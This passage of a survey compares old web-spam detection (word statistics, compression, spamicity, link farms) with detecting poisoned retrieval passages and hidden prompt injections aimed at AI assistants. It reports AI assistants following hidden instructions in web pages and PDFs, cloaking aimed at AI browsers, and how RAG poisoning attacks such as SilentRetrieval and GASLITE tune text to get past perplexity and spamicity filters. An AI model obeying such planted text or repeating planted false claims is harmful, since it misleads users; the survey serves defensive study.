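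Fluent false answers fit the taxonomy worst. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina defined spam by a gap between a page's rank and its true value. A well-written passage that names the wrong chief executive of OpenAI is relevant to a question about that job, so a retriever that measures relevance should rank it highly. The passage has little value only because it is false, and its wording may not reveal that.

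### Hidden text and cloaking aimed at AI systems

Unlike a web spammer, an attacker who plants a file in a company's document store may not have to hide anything, because few people read the individual passages, though an attacker using a public website often does. In the cases from 2025 and 2026, attackers used the same tricks as the old web spammers, but mostly to hide the payload.

Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, explains why hidden text reaches a model. He published a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions for AI assistants, one of which asked them to say that a £52 subscription was free. Programs that extract text from a web page ignore the style rules that control how it looks. They therefore kept three hidden instructions: one in white on a white background, one in a block that browsers don't display, and one in an element a single pixel wide.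 They also kept a visible note addressed to AI assistants, but dropped the instructions in a code comment and in the description of an image.

PDF files have the same weakness. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz with an extra problem in invisible text. Both noticed something odd about the document but solved the hidden problem anyway.

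Those were experiments, but hidden text also appears in real documents. *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) reports white-on-white text in a US court filing. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments.

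Most messages to AI systems are harmless, though. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, searched the headers of 217 million responses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Headers are technical lines that a server sends with a page and that browsers don't show. Of the 7,959 sites whose headers addressed AI agents, only 30 attempted an injection, so a filter that blocked every such message would be wrong about more than 99% of these sites.

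Cloaking has also returned. In October 2025 the security company SPLX built test sites that sent one page to ordinary browsers and another to OpenAI's Atlas browser, ChatGPT and Perplexity (*OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack*, 2025). The server only had to check the name the visiting program gave in its request. The Hacker News (2025) calls this a variation on search engine cloaking. SPLX showed that the trick works but did not measure how many sites use it.

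### Comparing the visible page with the extracted text

An operator can look for hidden text by comparing the text extracted from each document for the index with what a person would see when the page or PDF is rendered. Words that appear only in the extracted text are invisible to readers, and the operator can remove them before computing embeddings.

This check works with any ranking method because it doesn't use ranking. Hidden text can affect BM25, a dense retriever or a language model only if the extractor passes it on, and it stays hidden only if the rendered page doesn't show it. Every successful use of hidden text therefore produces a difference between the extracted text and the rendered page, and an attacker can't remove that difference by rewording a trigger, even if the new wording avoids a word filter.

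A browser can list the text it displays. This list leaves out blocks that the style rules switch off but still includes white text on a white background, so the check must also examine colour, size and position, or read a screenshot with character recognition. On Saxton's page, a thorough check would catch three of the four instructions that came through but miss the fourth, a note in plain view.

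To detect cloaking, the crawler's operator has to download the page a second time as an ordinary browser. One download isn't enough because, if the server sends the AI crawler a special page, that page's extracted text will match its rendered version. Wu and Davison's 2005 method of repeated downloads needs little change for this purpose. To catch servers that recognise crawlers by network address, the second request must come from an address with no known link to the operator.

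The text a crawler reads can differ from what a visitor sees for innocent reasons. Websites have menus that open on a click and labels meant only for screen readers. Some marketers also send AI crawlers a simplified page because they believe it is easier to read, though the marketing company Conductor advises against this. Operators can avoid most disputes about intent by keeping the page but indexing only what an ordinary visitor sees. This loses some useful labels.

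The comparison has to happen when the document enters the corpus, because an index of plain passages no longer contains the layout. The comparison also cannot detect poisoned text that is visible to readers, such as a PoisonedRAG passage in a wiki article.

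## How did search engines use the text of a page to find spam?

Spirin and Han explain in their survey that spam text had unusual statistics because programs generated most of it and nobody expected people to read it. In 2006, Ntoulas and colleagues at UCLA and Microsoft Research made the best-known attempt to measure these statistics. They looked for features common to all spam pages, as the 2005 taxonomy had proposed.

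Their 17,168 hand-judged pages were a random sample of the English pages among 105 million that Microsoft's MSN Search had collected in August 2004, and 2,364 of them were spam. MSN's crawler already used several spam filters, so the spam in the sample had got past those filters.

Ntoulas and colleagues wanted detectors that used little enough computation to run on every page before anyone searched for it. Most of their features can be computed from only the page and word statistics for the whole collection.

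### Word counts and page code

The simplest features are counts and shares:

| Feature | Typical page | Where spam was common |
|---|---|---|
| Words on the page | Median 281 | Longer pages, though under half were spam at almost every length |
| Words in the title | Median about 5 | Over half of pages with 24 or more |
| Average word length | 5 letters | Half of pages averaging 8 letters, and every sampled page averaging 10 |
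| Share of words that are link text | Median 15% | Slightly more common at high shares |
| Visible text as a share of the page's size | Median about 10% | High shares |
| Share of the page's words that are among the 200 most frequent in English pages | Median about 38% | Low shares |
| Share of the 500 most frequent words that appear on the page | Median 13% | 75% or more |

Long words were a sign of spam because some spammers ran words together, as in "downloadvideo", to match queries typed without spaces. Visible text tended to make up a larger share of spam pages than of normal pages, even though spammers also hid text. Most of a normal page's size is code for layout and scripts, and spammers who wrote only for search engines rarely bothered with design.

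The last two features both measure a page's use of frequent words, such as "the" and "of". The first is the share of the page's words that are frequent. This share is low when a spammer picks words at random from a dictionary, but he could raise it by adding "the" a few hundred times. The second feature guards against this by measuring what share of the 500 frequent words appears on the page. A page consisting only of the word "a" would score 100% on the first feature and 1/500 on the second.

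### Compression

Spammers often repeated the same text many times on a page. To measure repetition, Ntoulas and colleagues compressed each page with gzip, a common compression program, and divided the original size by the compressed size. Gzip replaces a repeated string with a pointer that gives the string's length and how far back the earlier copy is. It then gives frequent symbols shorter codes.

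Suppose a page repeats "cheap flights" and a space 20 times, for 280 characters in total. Gzip stores the phrase once, letter by letter, and then uses two pointers to copy the remaining 266 characters, because one pointer can copy at most 258. With the file's fixed header and checksum, the result is about 38 bytes, so the compression ratio is 280/38, or about 7.4.

A normal paragraph of 280 characters about a trip to Lisbon has few repeated strings, and most of them are short, so gzip saves space mainly by using shorter codes for common letters. It also has to store the list of codes. The compressed paragraph is roughly 200 bytes, a compression ratio of 1.4.

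Longer texts compress better because they contain more repeats and because the header and other fixed overhead make up a smaller share of the compressed file. The median page in the study had a compression ratio of 2.1. Of the sampled pages with a ratio of at least 4, 70% were spam. Compression made 4.8% of all pages larger. Most of these were very short, so the fixed overhead added more bytes than compression saved.

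### Likelihood of word sequences

A spammer can get past the word counts by picking random words in the same proportions as normal English. The page then has enough "the" and "of", but its words are in a meaningless order. Checking grammar took too much computation at the time, so Ntoulas and colleagues checked whether people commonly write the short sequences of words found on a page.

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. The probability P of an n-gram is the number of times it occurs in the collection, divided by the total number of n-grams there. A page with k overlapping n-grams gets the score

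IndepLH = −(1/k) × Σ log P(n-gram)

where the sum runs over all k of them. The paper calls this the independent likelihood, because it treats the n-grams as if they were independent of each other. Despite the name, a high score means that the text is unlikely. For example, take a text with two 3-grams, one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other of 1 in 100 million. With logarithms to base 10, the score is (4 + 8)/2 = 6. Dividing by k keeps long pages from scoring higher just because they are long.

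This score penalises rare subjects. "Polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons" is a rare 3-gram, although it is normal in a chemistry text. The conditional likelihood reduces the problem by asking how predictable the last word is, given the words before it:

CondLH = −(1/k) × Σ log P(last word | the n − 1 words before it)

The probability inside the sum is P(n-gram) divided by P(its first n − 1 words). The phrase "polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons" adds little to the score because "hydrocarbons" very often follows "polycyclic aromatic". The phrase "plane tickets thing", from the travel spammer's maxim about tact, adds a lot because "thing" hardly ever follows "plane tickets".

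On both measures, spam was more common at the two ends of the scale than in the middle. Ntoulas and colleagues suggest that the improbable pages contained random text and the very predictable ones were repetitive. A filter that rejects only improbable text therefore misses the very predictable spam.

Detectors today usually use a language model instead of n-gram counts. They measure perplexity, which is how poorly the model predicts a text. As with CondLH, they average the negative logarithms of the word probabilities, but the model bases each probability on all the text before the word. They then convert the average from a logarithm back into an ordinary number.

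### Combining the features

No feature worked well alone. Compression did best, but it found only 660 of the 2,364 spam pages (27.9%) and misclassified 2,068 pages in total, or 12.0% of the sample. Labeling every page as non-spam would have misclassified 13.8%.

Ntoulas and colleagues then gave all the features to C4.5, a program that builds a decision tree. These included the features described above, n-grams of other lengths, 20 checks for specific phrases such as "privacy policy", and eight features from earlier work. The tree applies one test to a page at a time, such as whether its IndepLH for 5-grams is above 13.73, and each result leads to another test or to a label of spam or non-spam. C4.5 selects the tests that best separate spam from non-spam pages in the training data.

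They also tried two ways of combining ten trees. In bagging, they trained each tree on a different random sample of the training pages and took a majority vote. In boosting, they trained each new tree with more weight on the pages that earlier trees had misclassified, then took a weighted vote. They tested every method on pages left out of its training.

| Method | Spam found (of 2,364) | Honest pages flagged (of 14,804) | Precision |
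|---|---|---|---|
| Compression ratio alone | 660 (27.9%) | 364 | 64.5% |
| One tree, all features | 1,940 (82.1%) | 364 | 84.2% |
| Ten trees, bagging | 1,995 (84.4%) | 193 | 91.2% |
| Ten trees, boosting | 2,037 (86.2%) | 199 | 91.1% |

The single tree flagged the same number of honest pages as compression alone but found almost three times as much spam. With boosting, the false positive rate (the share of honest pages wrongly flagged) was 1.3%. Precision, the share of flagged pages that were spam, also depends on how common spam is, so the same error rates would give far lower precision where very few texts are bad.

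A combination of features is also harder to evade. A spammer can raise a page's share of frequent words by adding more of them, but Ntoulas and colleagues thought it would be hard to fool all the features at once. They still expected accuracy to fall as spammers adapted, and argued that a detector succeeds if it makes spam unprofitable, even if some gets through.

### Tests on other collections

The features did much worse in the next large test. In *Know your Neighbors*, Castillo, Donato and colleagues (2006) used most of them, plus some others, on a May 2006 crawl of British websites. Using text alone, their bagged trees found 64.9% of spam sites, with a false positive rate of 3.7%. Their F-measure, which combines precision with the share of spam found, was 0.683, compared with 0.877 for the bagged trees of Ntoulas and colleagues. One of the features, average word length, was almost the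 same in spam and non-spam pages.

Castillo and colleagues conclude that the British spam read much more like non-spam text. They also judged whole sites, whereas Ntoulas and colleagues judged single pages, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. Castillo and colleagues added a feature that was among the more useful ones, the share of a page's words that are popular search terms in a search engine's log.

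Better learning methods made up some of the loss. Erdélyi, Benczúr and colleagues tested many combinations of classifiers on a later British collection in *The Classification Power of Web Features* (2014). They report the AUC, the probability that a random spam site gets a higher spam score than a random honest one. Just 24 easily computed text features gave an AUC of 0.841, close to the 0.852 that won a 2008 competition on the same data. Adding more text features and the weights of 10,000 individual words raised it to 0.893.

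On a collection of European sites, the same 24 features scored only 0.726, while the larger set with individual words scored 0.891. Erdélyi and colleagues think the British scores may be too high, because sites from one domain could appear in both the training and the test data. The European collection kept such sites together. So summary statistics seem to transfer less well to new sites than individual words do.

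### Spamicity

All these classifiers need thousands of pages that people have labelled, and spammers' methods change. In *A Spamicity Approach to Web Spam Detection* (2008), Zhou, Pei and Tang proposed spamicity, a score that needs no labelled examples. They wanted it to run in a web browser, which has no copy of the web to learn from. They define one version for links and two for words. Later work mostly uses the word version called utility-based term spamicity.

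It starts from the spammer's goal. If search engines rank by TFIDF, a term spammer wants the highest possible TFIDF score for the words on his page. Zhou and colleagues therefore compare the page's actual score with the highest score that a page of the same length could get from the same words:

UTSpam(p) = TFIDF(p, Q) / TFIDFmax(p)

Q is the set of different words on page p, excluding very common ones such as "the". If the page has n different words and l words in total, TFIDF reaches its maximum when every word appears once and the rarest word, the one with the highest IDF, fills the remaining places. The rarest word then has a term frequency of 1 − (n − 1)/l, and each of the others has 1/l. A score near 1 means that the page's TFIDF is close to the maximum possible with its words.

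Suppose a page has ten words in total, made up of "lens" (IDF 50), "camera" (IDF 10) and "shop" (IDF 5). The maximum comes from using "lens" eight times and the others once each: 0.8 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 41.5. Three possible pages compare as follows:

| Uses of "lens", "camera", "shop" | TFIDF | Spamicity |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 3 | 24.5 | 0.59 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 37.5 | 0.90 |
| 1, 8, 1 | 13.5 | 0.33 |

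The second page is stuffed with the rarest word and gets a high score. The third is stuffed even more heavily with "camera" but scores lower than the balanced page, because repeating a more common word raises total TFIDF less. A spammer who cares only about the query "camera" would still repeat that word. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, saying that their formula is less accurate because it assumes every word is equally likely to appear in a query.

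Zhou and colleagues tested the score on 8,239 labelled pages from the 2006 British collection, of which 767 were spam. The score worked best with a cut-off of 0.65, but a decision tree based on the features of Ntoulas and colleagues did better, finding 83.1% of the spam with 82.0% precision. The tree also did much better than it had when Castillo and colleagues tested it on the same collection. The teams prepared the labels differently, which may explain part of the gap. For example, Zhou and colleagues left out borderline cases.

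Their second term score did better than the tree. It combines six measures with equal weights. Four count repetition in the body, title, meta tags and anchor text. The other two measure the share of words that are invisible and the share of the web address made up of keywords.

In *OSD*, Zhou and Pei (2009) turned the method into a browser plug-in, and later papers often call the word score by the plug-in's name. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, this score is the usual automatic spam check on documents that attackers have altered to fool neural ranking models. *FlippedRAG* (2025) applies it to poisoned documents in a RAG system.

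### Splitting pages into passages

Several of these signals depend on a page's code, so they can't be computed from an index of plain passages. They are title length, the share of link text, the share of visible text and five of the six measures in Zhou and colleagues' second score. Spirin and Han also describe detectors that compare text across pages. One checks whether pages on the same site have suspiciously similar word counts, and another checks whether a blog comment uses very different language from the page it links to. These detectors need a record of each passage's source and links.

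Other features use only words but need long texts. *PRADA* (2022), which describes an attack on neural rankers, reports that web documents in one standard collection average 1,129 words and passages in its companion collection average 58. A 58-word passage can contain at most 11.6% of the 500 most frequent words, so it cannot reach the 75% level where spam was most common. The word count is also of little use if the operator makes every passage the same length.

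Compression can still detect a passage that repeats itself, but not text that a spammer repeated once every few hundred words. Splitting the page puts each copy in a different passage, and each passage looks normal. Non-spam passages also have lower compression ratios than non-spam pages, so an operator would need a new cut-off.

Spamicity also changes with length. If no word in a passage repeats, the frequencies can be arranged in only one way, so the actual score equals the maximum and spamicity is exactly 1, even for a legitimate passage. Short texts are more likely to have no repeated words. Published cut-offs vary widely: *PRADA* tests values from 0.05 to 0.08 on full documents, while Chen, He and colleagues (2023), in *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval*, tuned theirs to between 0.14 and 0.36 on passages. At best, they classified about 59% of texts correctly, where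 guessing would get 50%.

Average word length, the share of frequent words and the two likelihood scores can be calculated for a single passage, without the page's code or the rest of its text. These measures vary more between legitimate passages than between legitimate pages, because each average covers fewer words. But ten strange words also change a passage's average much more, since they make up about 17% of a 58-word passage and less than 1% of a 1,129-word page.

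## Do word counts and fluency still give a poisoned passage away?

Most tests of the old content checks on poisoned text come from attack designers who wanted to show that their attack avoids detection. *FlippedRAG* covers the widest range of checks. Its attack is designed to shift a system's answers towards one side of controversial questions, such as whether schools should use corporal punishment. The attacker tells the chatbot to copy out the passages it has retrieved and trains an imitation of the retriever on them. He then uses the imitation to find a short trigger, which he adds to real documents that argue for his side.

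The paper reports the same checks on other kinds of poisoned text. One was PoisonedRAG, which puts a copy of the user's question in front of a payload written by a language model. Another, which the paper calls Disinformation, was a model-written argument with nothing added to help retrieval.

### Repeated words

Spamicity compares a text's TFIDF score with the highest score that its words could produce. The detector flags every text that scores above a cut-off:

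| Text | Cut-off 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 67.5% | 88.8% | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| FlippedRAG | 2.5% | 9.0% | 24.8% | 51.5% |
| Disinformation | 1.3% | 4.7% | 11.6% | 27.9% |
| Clean documents | 0.3% | 2.0% | 7.2% | 21.7% |

At a cut-off of 0.25, the check catches 88.8% of PoisonedRAG texts and wrongly flags 2.0% of clean documents. Compression, the best single feature in the 2006 study by Ntoulas and colleagues, caught only 27.9% of spam pages at a similar false positive rate. The PoisonedRAG texts probably score high because they copy the question, and a payload on the same subject repeats the question's rarest words.

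FlippedRAG's texts are much harder to separate from clean ones. A cut-off of 0.2 catches about a quarter of them, and a cut-off low enough to catch half also flags more than a fifth of clean documents.

The second check was keyword density, here the share of a text's words that also occur in the user's question. *FlippedRAG* measured it over the whole text and in every window of 20, 50 and 100 words, and recorded the densest window of each size. Small windows help because the words of a copied question are close together. A ten-word question fills half of a 20-word window but only a tenth of a 100-word text. In the densest 20-word window, the average density was 52.9% for PoisonedRAG, 13.2% for FlippedRAG and 10.0% for clean documents. Over the whole text, the averages were 18.4%, 6.4% and 4.4%.

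This version of the check needs the user's question, so an operator can run it only after retrieval, on the few passages the model is about to read. It also risks removing good answers, which naturally use the question's words. Chen and colleagues found this problem with classifiers trained to spot manipulated passages. A classifier that read the query with the passage made fewer mistakes overall than one that read only the passage. But it discarded an average of 0.13 relevant passages per query, compared with 0.02 for the passage-only classifier, and the search results got worse.

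### Synonyms

PRADA, the 2022 attack on neural rankers, avoids repetition by replacing words in a document with synonyms. In one altered page about Japan's government, "today" became "currently" and "useful" became "helpful". In the attack's first tests, which used full web documents, a spamicity cut-off of 0.08 flagged 7.1% of PRADA's documents and 81.0% of documents stuffed with query words. Lowering the cut-off to 0.05 raised these rates to 19.2% and 99.4%.

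A 2023 attack designed for dense retrievers also swaps synonyms, taking them from documents that the retriever already returns for the query and rejecting any that make the sentence too unnatural. At a spamicity cut-off of 0.08, the detector flagged 6.9% of the documents this attack altered, compared with 10.1% for PRADA and 31.4% for documents with inserted query words. Neither test reports the detector's false positive rate, so it may flag the synonym attacks no more often than unaltered documents.

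On short passages, spamicity did slightly worse than guessing against PRADA. With the cut-off Chen and colleagues chose for all attacks together, it flagged 25.8% of PRADA's passages and 28.1% of the originals. Replacing one copy of a repeated word with a synonym reduces the repetition that spamicity measures.

However, the swaps introduce errors. In the page about Japan, "constitutional monarchy" became "constitution monarchy". These errors hardly change a word count, but they make the text harder for a language model to predict. In the 2023 tests, the average perplexity was 43.1 for the original documents, 86.3 for PRADA's and 58.1 for the newer attack's.

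### Perplexity

Perplexity, the modern counterpart of the n-gram likelihood scores, has this formula for a text of k tokens:

PPL = exp(−(1/k) × Σ ln P(token | all tokens before it))

Suppose a language model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. The text's perplexity is the fourth root of 2 × 4 × 8 × 16, or about 5.7. This means the average uncertainty per token is the same as in a choice among about 5.7 equally likely tokens.

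N-gram counts work poorly for new phrases, because a sequence missing from the collection has a count of zero, but a language model can give a sensible probability to a phrase that wasn't in its training data. Most tests of poisoned passages use GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019.

Chen and colleagues compared perplexity with other detectors on about 10,000 manipulated MS MARCO passages, each paired with its original. They made the passages with three attacks on neural rankers. PRADA replaces words with synonyms. PAT adds a few trigger tokens to the start of a passage and limits how unnatural they can be. IDEM has a language model write a sentence that connects the query to the passage.

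The grammar detector was a language model trained on acceptable and unacceptable English sentences. The last row of the table shows results for a RoBERTa classifier trained on examples of all three attacks. The classifier received the passages without the queries.

| Detector | PRADA caught | PAT caught | IDEM caught | Originals wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spamicity | 25.8% | 44.7% | 68.9% | 28.5% |
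| Perplexity | 76.4% | 45.4% | 27.6% | 26.5% |
| Grammar | 85.8% | 86.6% | 44.5% | 26.2% |
| Trained classifier | 99.6% | 99.9% | 93.6% | 1.6% |

Spamicity and perplexity catch different attacks. IDEM's connecting sentences are fluent but tend to repeat the query's words, so spamicity does best on them and perplexity barely beats guessing. Perplexity works better than spamicity on PRADA's synonyms.

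The first three detectors flag more than a quarter of unmanipulated passages. To measure the effect on search results, Chen and colleagues put up to three manipulated passages per query among as many as 1,000 candidates and removed every passage that a detector flagged. They scored each query as 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or zero if no relevant passage reached the top ten. The average score was 0.392 before the attack and 0.360 after it. Filtering by perplexity lowered it to 0.273, and filtering by spamicity lowered it to 0.122. Both filters reduced the score more than the attack did because they removed relevant passages.

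Raising the perplexity cut-off from 44 to 472 avoided this damage, but the filter caught only about 1% of the manipulated passages. The grammar detector had the same problem. Only the trained classifiers that ignored the query improved the results, to about 0.385.

Those classifiers detect only attacks like the ones in their training data. A RoBERTa classifier trained on PRADA alone caught 99.8% of PRADA's passages, 0.4% of PAT's and none of IDEM's. Perplexity filtering requires no examples of attacks, so it can flag a new attack that makes text less natural.

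### Strings made for a retriever

Perplexity works much better on the long meaningless strings that attackers optimise against a dense retriever. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) measured several attacks on a collection of 361,000 passages, with one poisoned passage per question. The detector flagged any passage with a GPT-2 perplexity above 50, which included slightly under 5% of the unpoisoned passages.

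| Text | Average perplexity | Flagged | Reached the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest passages | 28.4 | Just under 5% | |
| Strings by Zhong and colleagues' method | 847.2 | 94.2% | 72.3% |
| PoisonedRAG | 412.6 | 78.6% | 78.6% |
| GASLITE, with a fluency limit | 38.6 | 12.3% | 76.8% |
| SilentRetrieval | 32.4 | 8.7% | 84.6% |

SilentRetrieval, Qian's own attack, starts with the passage the retriever already ranks first for the question. The attacker changes three tokens at a time to bring the passage closer to the question, and rejects any version with a perplexity above 50. A language model then adds a sentence that states the false answer in the style of the passage. The detector flags the resulting passages less than twice as often as honest text.

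*GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) tested perplexity differently. The attacker writes ten passages to target many questions about one subject. Each passage is a fixed statement, such as a claim that Voldemort was right all along, followed by a trigger of up to 100 tokens. An attack on a question succeeds if any of the ten passages appears in the top ten results. Without filtering, the attack on the retriever E5 succeeded on an average of 70% of questions not used during optimisation.

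Ben-Tov and Sharif set the filter's cut-off at the highest perplexity of any honest passage, so that it removed no honest text. Even this lenient filter reduced the attack's success, because the ordinary triggers were so unnatural. They then added a perplexity penalty to the attack's objective. In the first version of their paper, this fluent attack kept roughly half of the original success, and its perplexity scores matched those of honest passages. In the later version, the attack is also limited to tokens that GPT-2 rates among the most likely 1%, and it kept most of its success.

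One of the fluent triggers includes the words "Today, actor Will Smith has been cast David Gilway". A reader can tell that something is wrong, but each phrase is ordinary enough for GPT-2 to assign it low perplexity, so these triggers can pass a perplexity filter without making sense.

Ben-Tov and Sharif found that triggers shortened to ten tokens also got past the filter well, although their perplexity was slightly higher than that of the fluent ones. One example was "So wizard tickets ideally ages Radcliffe trilogy typically 194 movies".

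Short triggers are hard to catch because perplexity is averaged over all the tokens in a passage. For example, a normal passage might have 100 tokens and a perplexity of 28. Adding ten tokens that the model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 each would raise the perplexity to only about 48 if the other probabilities stayed the same, which is still below Qian's cut-off. A passage made entirely of such tokens would have a perplexity of 10,000.

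An operator could score the text in windows of 10 or 20 tokens, as *FlippedRAG* did for keyword density. The trigger would then stand out, but so would product codes, chemical names and lists of foreign place names. The number of legitimate passages flagged would depend on the collection, and none of the four studies measured it.

### Text that is too predictable

A poisoned passage can also have unusually low perplexity. *FlippedRAG* reports that the PoisonedRAG and Disinformation texts had far lower perplexity than clean documents when measured with GPT-2. Their perplexity is probably low because language models wrote them. A model usually generates words to which it assigns high probability, and other models tend to assign those words high probability too. The copied question cannot be the main cause, since Disinformation texts have none. FlippedRAG's texts had about the same perplexity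 as clean documents because most of their words come from real documents.

A filter that rejects only high perplexity would therefore miss these texts, much as it would have missed the very predictable spam of 2006.

Qian reports the opposite result for PoisonedRAG, an average perplexity of 412.6 compared with 28.4 for honest text. The two studies probably tested different versions of the attack. *FlippedRAG* used the black-box version, which copies the question word for word. Qian does not say which version he used, but each passage took 12 minutes, which suggests the white-box version. In that version, the attacker replaces tokens of the question to raise its similarity. His human judges also rated the passages much less fluent than honest ones. If this explanation is right, the attack's perplexity can fall above or below the normal range, depending on whether the attacker optimises the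 question.

A low score is a weaker clue now that many people write honest text with help from language models. It suggests that a model may have written a passage, but not that the author meant to deceive anyone. It could still be useful in a collection that should contain only older human writing. In a newspaper archive from before 2020, for example, a newly added passage with a very low score would be worth checking. In a company wiki where employees draft pages with a chatbot, the same rule would flag many honest pages. Standard legal wording and famous quotations also score low, because they appear many times in the model's training data.

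*FlippedRAG* compares the distributions of scores but does not set a lower cut-off or report how many unpoisoned texts such a cut-off would flag. That number would depend on the collection and would change as language models wrote more of its text.

An attacker should also be able to avoid unusually low perplexity easily. PRADA's synonym swaps doubled the perplexity of ordinary documents, so a few swaps could raise an overly predictable payload into the normal range. An attacker could also write 30 words by hand, or build on a real document as FlippedRAG does.

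A filter that requires both low perplexity and high keyword density would narrow the search to passages that look model-written and repeat the user's question, as black-box PoisonedRAG passages do. It could also flag legitimate help pages whose answers someone drafted with a model.

### Compression

*FlippedRAG*, Chen and colleagues, Ben-Tov and Sharif, and Qian all used detectors other than compression. The available evidence about the attacks suggests that compression would catch few of them.

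PoisonedRAG copies the question only once per passage, and the payload repeats a few of the question's words, so gzip would shrink the passage only slightly. Optimised strings contain many different tokens and probably compress worse than normal prose. An operator could look for unusually low compression ratios instead of high ones, but short legitimate passages have low ratios too.

The poisoned passages most likely to stand out are the keyword-stuffed ones that Zhong and colleagues made against BM25, and that attack failed anyway.

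Compressing several passages together might work better on PoisonedRAG. If five retrieved passages all begin with the same question, gzip can replace four of the copies with pointers. But legitimate passages copied from one source would also compress well, and an attacker could reword the question in each passage.

### What evasion costs the attacker

In the tests in *FlippedRAG*, avoiding the word-count checks lowered the average success rate only slightly. An attack succeeded if it moved the system's answer closer to the attacker's opinion. PoisonedRAG, which copies the question into the passage, succeeded on 56.7% of questions when the attacker wanted a supportive answer and 66.7% when the attacker wanted an opposing one, an average of 61.7%. FlippedRAG, which leaves the question out, succeeded on 63.3% and 53.3%, an average of 58.3%.

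All these percentages are multiples of one thirtieth, so the test apparently used 30 questions, and the averages differ by only one question. Answers also vary by chance, and 7% to 10% of them changed when the researchers asked the same questions twice without any attack.

An attacker could reword the question before planting it in the passage. The passage would then share few words with the user's question, so keyword density would no longer reveal it. None of these studies tested this, but *FlippedRAG* tested the reverse as a defence, using a language model to rewrite each user's question without its original words before the search. PoisonedRAG's success at producing supportive answers fell from 56.7% to 43.3%. Planting a reworded question would create a similar mismatch with the user's wording, and might reduce the attack's success by about as much.

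Qian measured the cost of staying fluent by running SilentRetrieval with three perplexity limits:

| Limit during the attack | Average perplexity | Reached the top ten | Model endorsed the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 53.7 | 87.9% | 59.1% |
| 50 | 32.4 | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| 30 | 24.7 | 76.3% | 49.2% |

Under the strictest limit, the poisoned passages were on average more predictable than honest ones, which scored 28.4, and they still reached the top ten for three quarters of the questions. If a defender lowered the cut-off to 30, the attacker's success rate would be about eight percentage points lower than with a limit of 50, but the filter would also reject a large share of honest passages.

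These figures assume that the attacker knows the retriever's parameters and can spend about 15 minutes on each passage. The attack depends less on that knowledge than the strings of Zhong and colleagues do. Passages that Qian optimised for Contriever reached the top ten on five other retrievers for an average of 64.7% of questions, probably because each began as a passage relevant to the question.

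An attacker who gives up optimisation altogether loses much more effectiveness. When Qian added the false sentence to the top-ranked passage without changing any other tokens, the edited passage reached the top ten for only 38.2% of questions, and the model endorsed the false answer for 14.7%. On *FlippedRAG*'s controversial questions, the Disinformation attack succeeded 40.0% and 36.7% of the time, well below the attacks that also targeted retrieval.

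A payload written for one factual question can do better. Zou and colleagues found that PoisonedRAG's payloads succeeded on 69% of Natural Questions even without the copied question.

Reaching questions across a whole subject is harder than reaching a single question. Ben-Tov and Sharif planted a single statement targeting a subject, without a trigger, and on seven of nine retrievers it never reached the top ten for questions about that subject. Adding an optimised trigger raised the average success to between 5% and nearly 100%, depending on the retriever. An attacker can often target one question without optimisation, but still needs it to influence many different questions with a few passages, and it leaves text that content checks can measure.

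### A false statement in good prose

One of the false claims that SilentRetrieval successfully planted is that Elton John wrote "Bohemian Rhapsody". Replacing his name with Freddie Mercury's in a short article with this claim would correct the error, but the article would have nearly the same word frequencies, the same sentence structure and the same number of words in common with the question. Spamicity and keyword density cannot distinguish the two versions, because they depend on which words the writer repeats, not on what the sentences mean.

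In *FlippedRAG*'s tests, a spamicity cut-off of 0.2 flagged 11.6% of Disinformation texts and 7.2% of clean documents. Keyword density in the densest 20-word window was 7.7% for Disinformation texts and 10.0% for clean documents. The only clear trace was low perplexity, which the same argument written by hand might not show.

A false fact does raise perplexity slightly. A language model that has learned who wrote the song gives "Freddie" a much higher probability than "Elton" after "written by". If the true name has a probability of 1 in 2 and the false one 1 in 1,000, swapping them raises the perplexity of a 100-token passage from 28 to about 29.8, assuming nothing else changes. Qian's honest passages had a standard deviation of 12.7, so this increase is too small to distinguish from ordinary differences between writers and subjects. A true statement about someone missing from the model's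 training data can raise perplexity just as much.

Asking a stronger model to read the passage helps only somewhat. Qian's GPT-4 filter caught 89.3% of the strings generated by Zhong and colleagues' method but only 14.2% of SilentRetrieval's passages. Qian does not report how many unpoisoned passages it flagged.

People also had difficulty spotting the poisoned passages. Ten annotators with experience in language research read 150 SilentRetrieval passages and 150 honest ones, mixed with passages from other attacks. They rated 14.7% of the SilentRetrieval passages as suspicious, compared with 7.3% of the honest ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They judged how the passages read, including whether the claims sounded plausible, but did not have to determine whether they were true.

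## How did search engines use links to find spam?

A content check examines only text that the spammer wrote and can rewrite. A page's incoming links are harder to fake because some come from other people, but spammers can still manipulate them. Castillo and colleagues cite a test in which Eiron and colleagues ranked 100 million pages by PageRank. Eleven of the top 20 were pornographic pages that had got there through link manipulation. To keep using links, search engines had to work out which ones spammers had arranged.

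### The most effective spam farm

In their taxonomy, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina split the total PageRank of any group of pages into four parts:

PR(group) = PR(static) + PR(in) − PR(out) − PR(sink)

The static part is the fixed amount that every page receives. PR(in) is the score that the group receives through links from outside pages, and PR(out) is the score that leaves through links to outside pages. PR(sink) is the score lost at pages with no outgoing links to pass it on.

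A spammer wants the first two parts to be large and the last two to be zero, so he puts all his pages into the farm, collects as many outside links as he can, never links to anyone else's pages and leaves no page without an outgoing link. The arrangement described earlier, in which the other pages link only to the target and the target links back to them, also concentrates the score on the target.

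Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, prove that no other arrangement gives the target a higher score. With k supporting pages, the target's PageRank is

p = [αλ + (1 − α)(αk + 1)/N] / (1 − α²)

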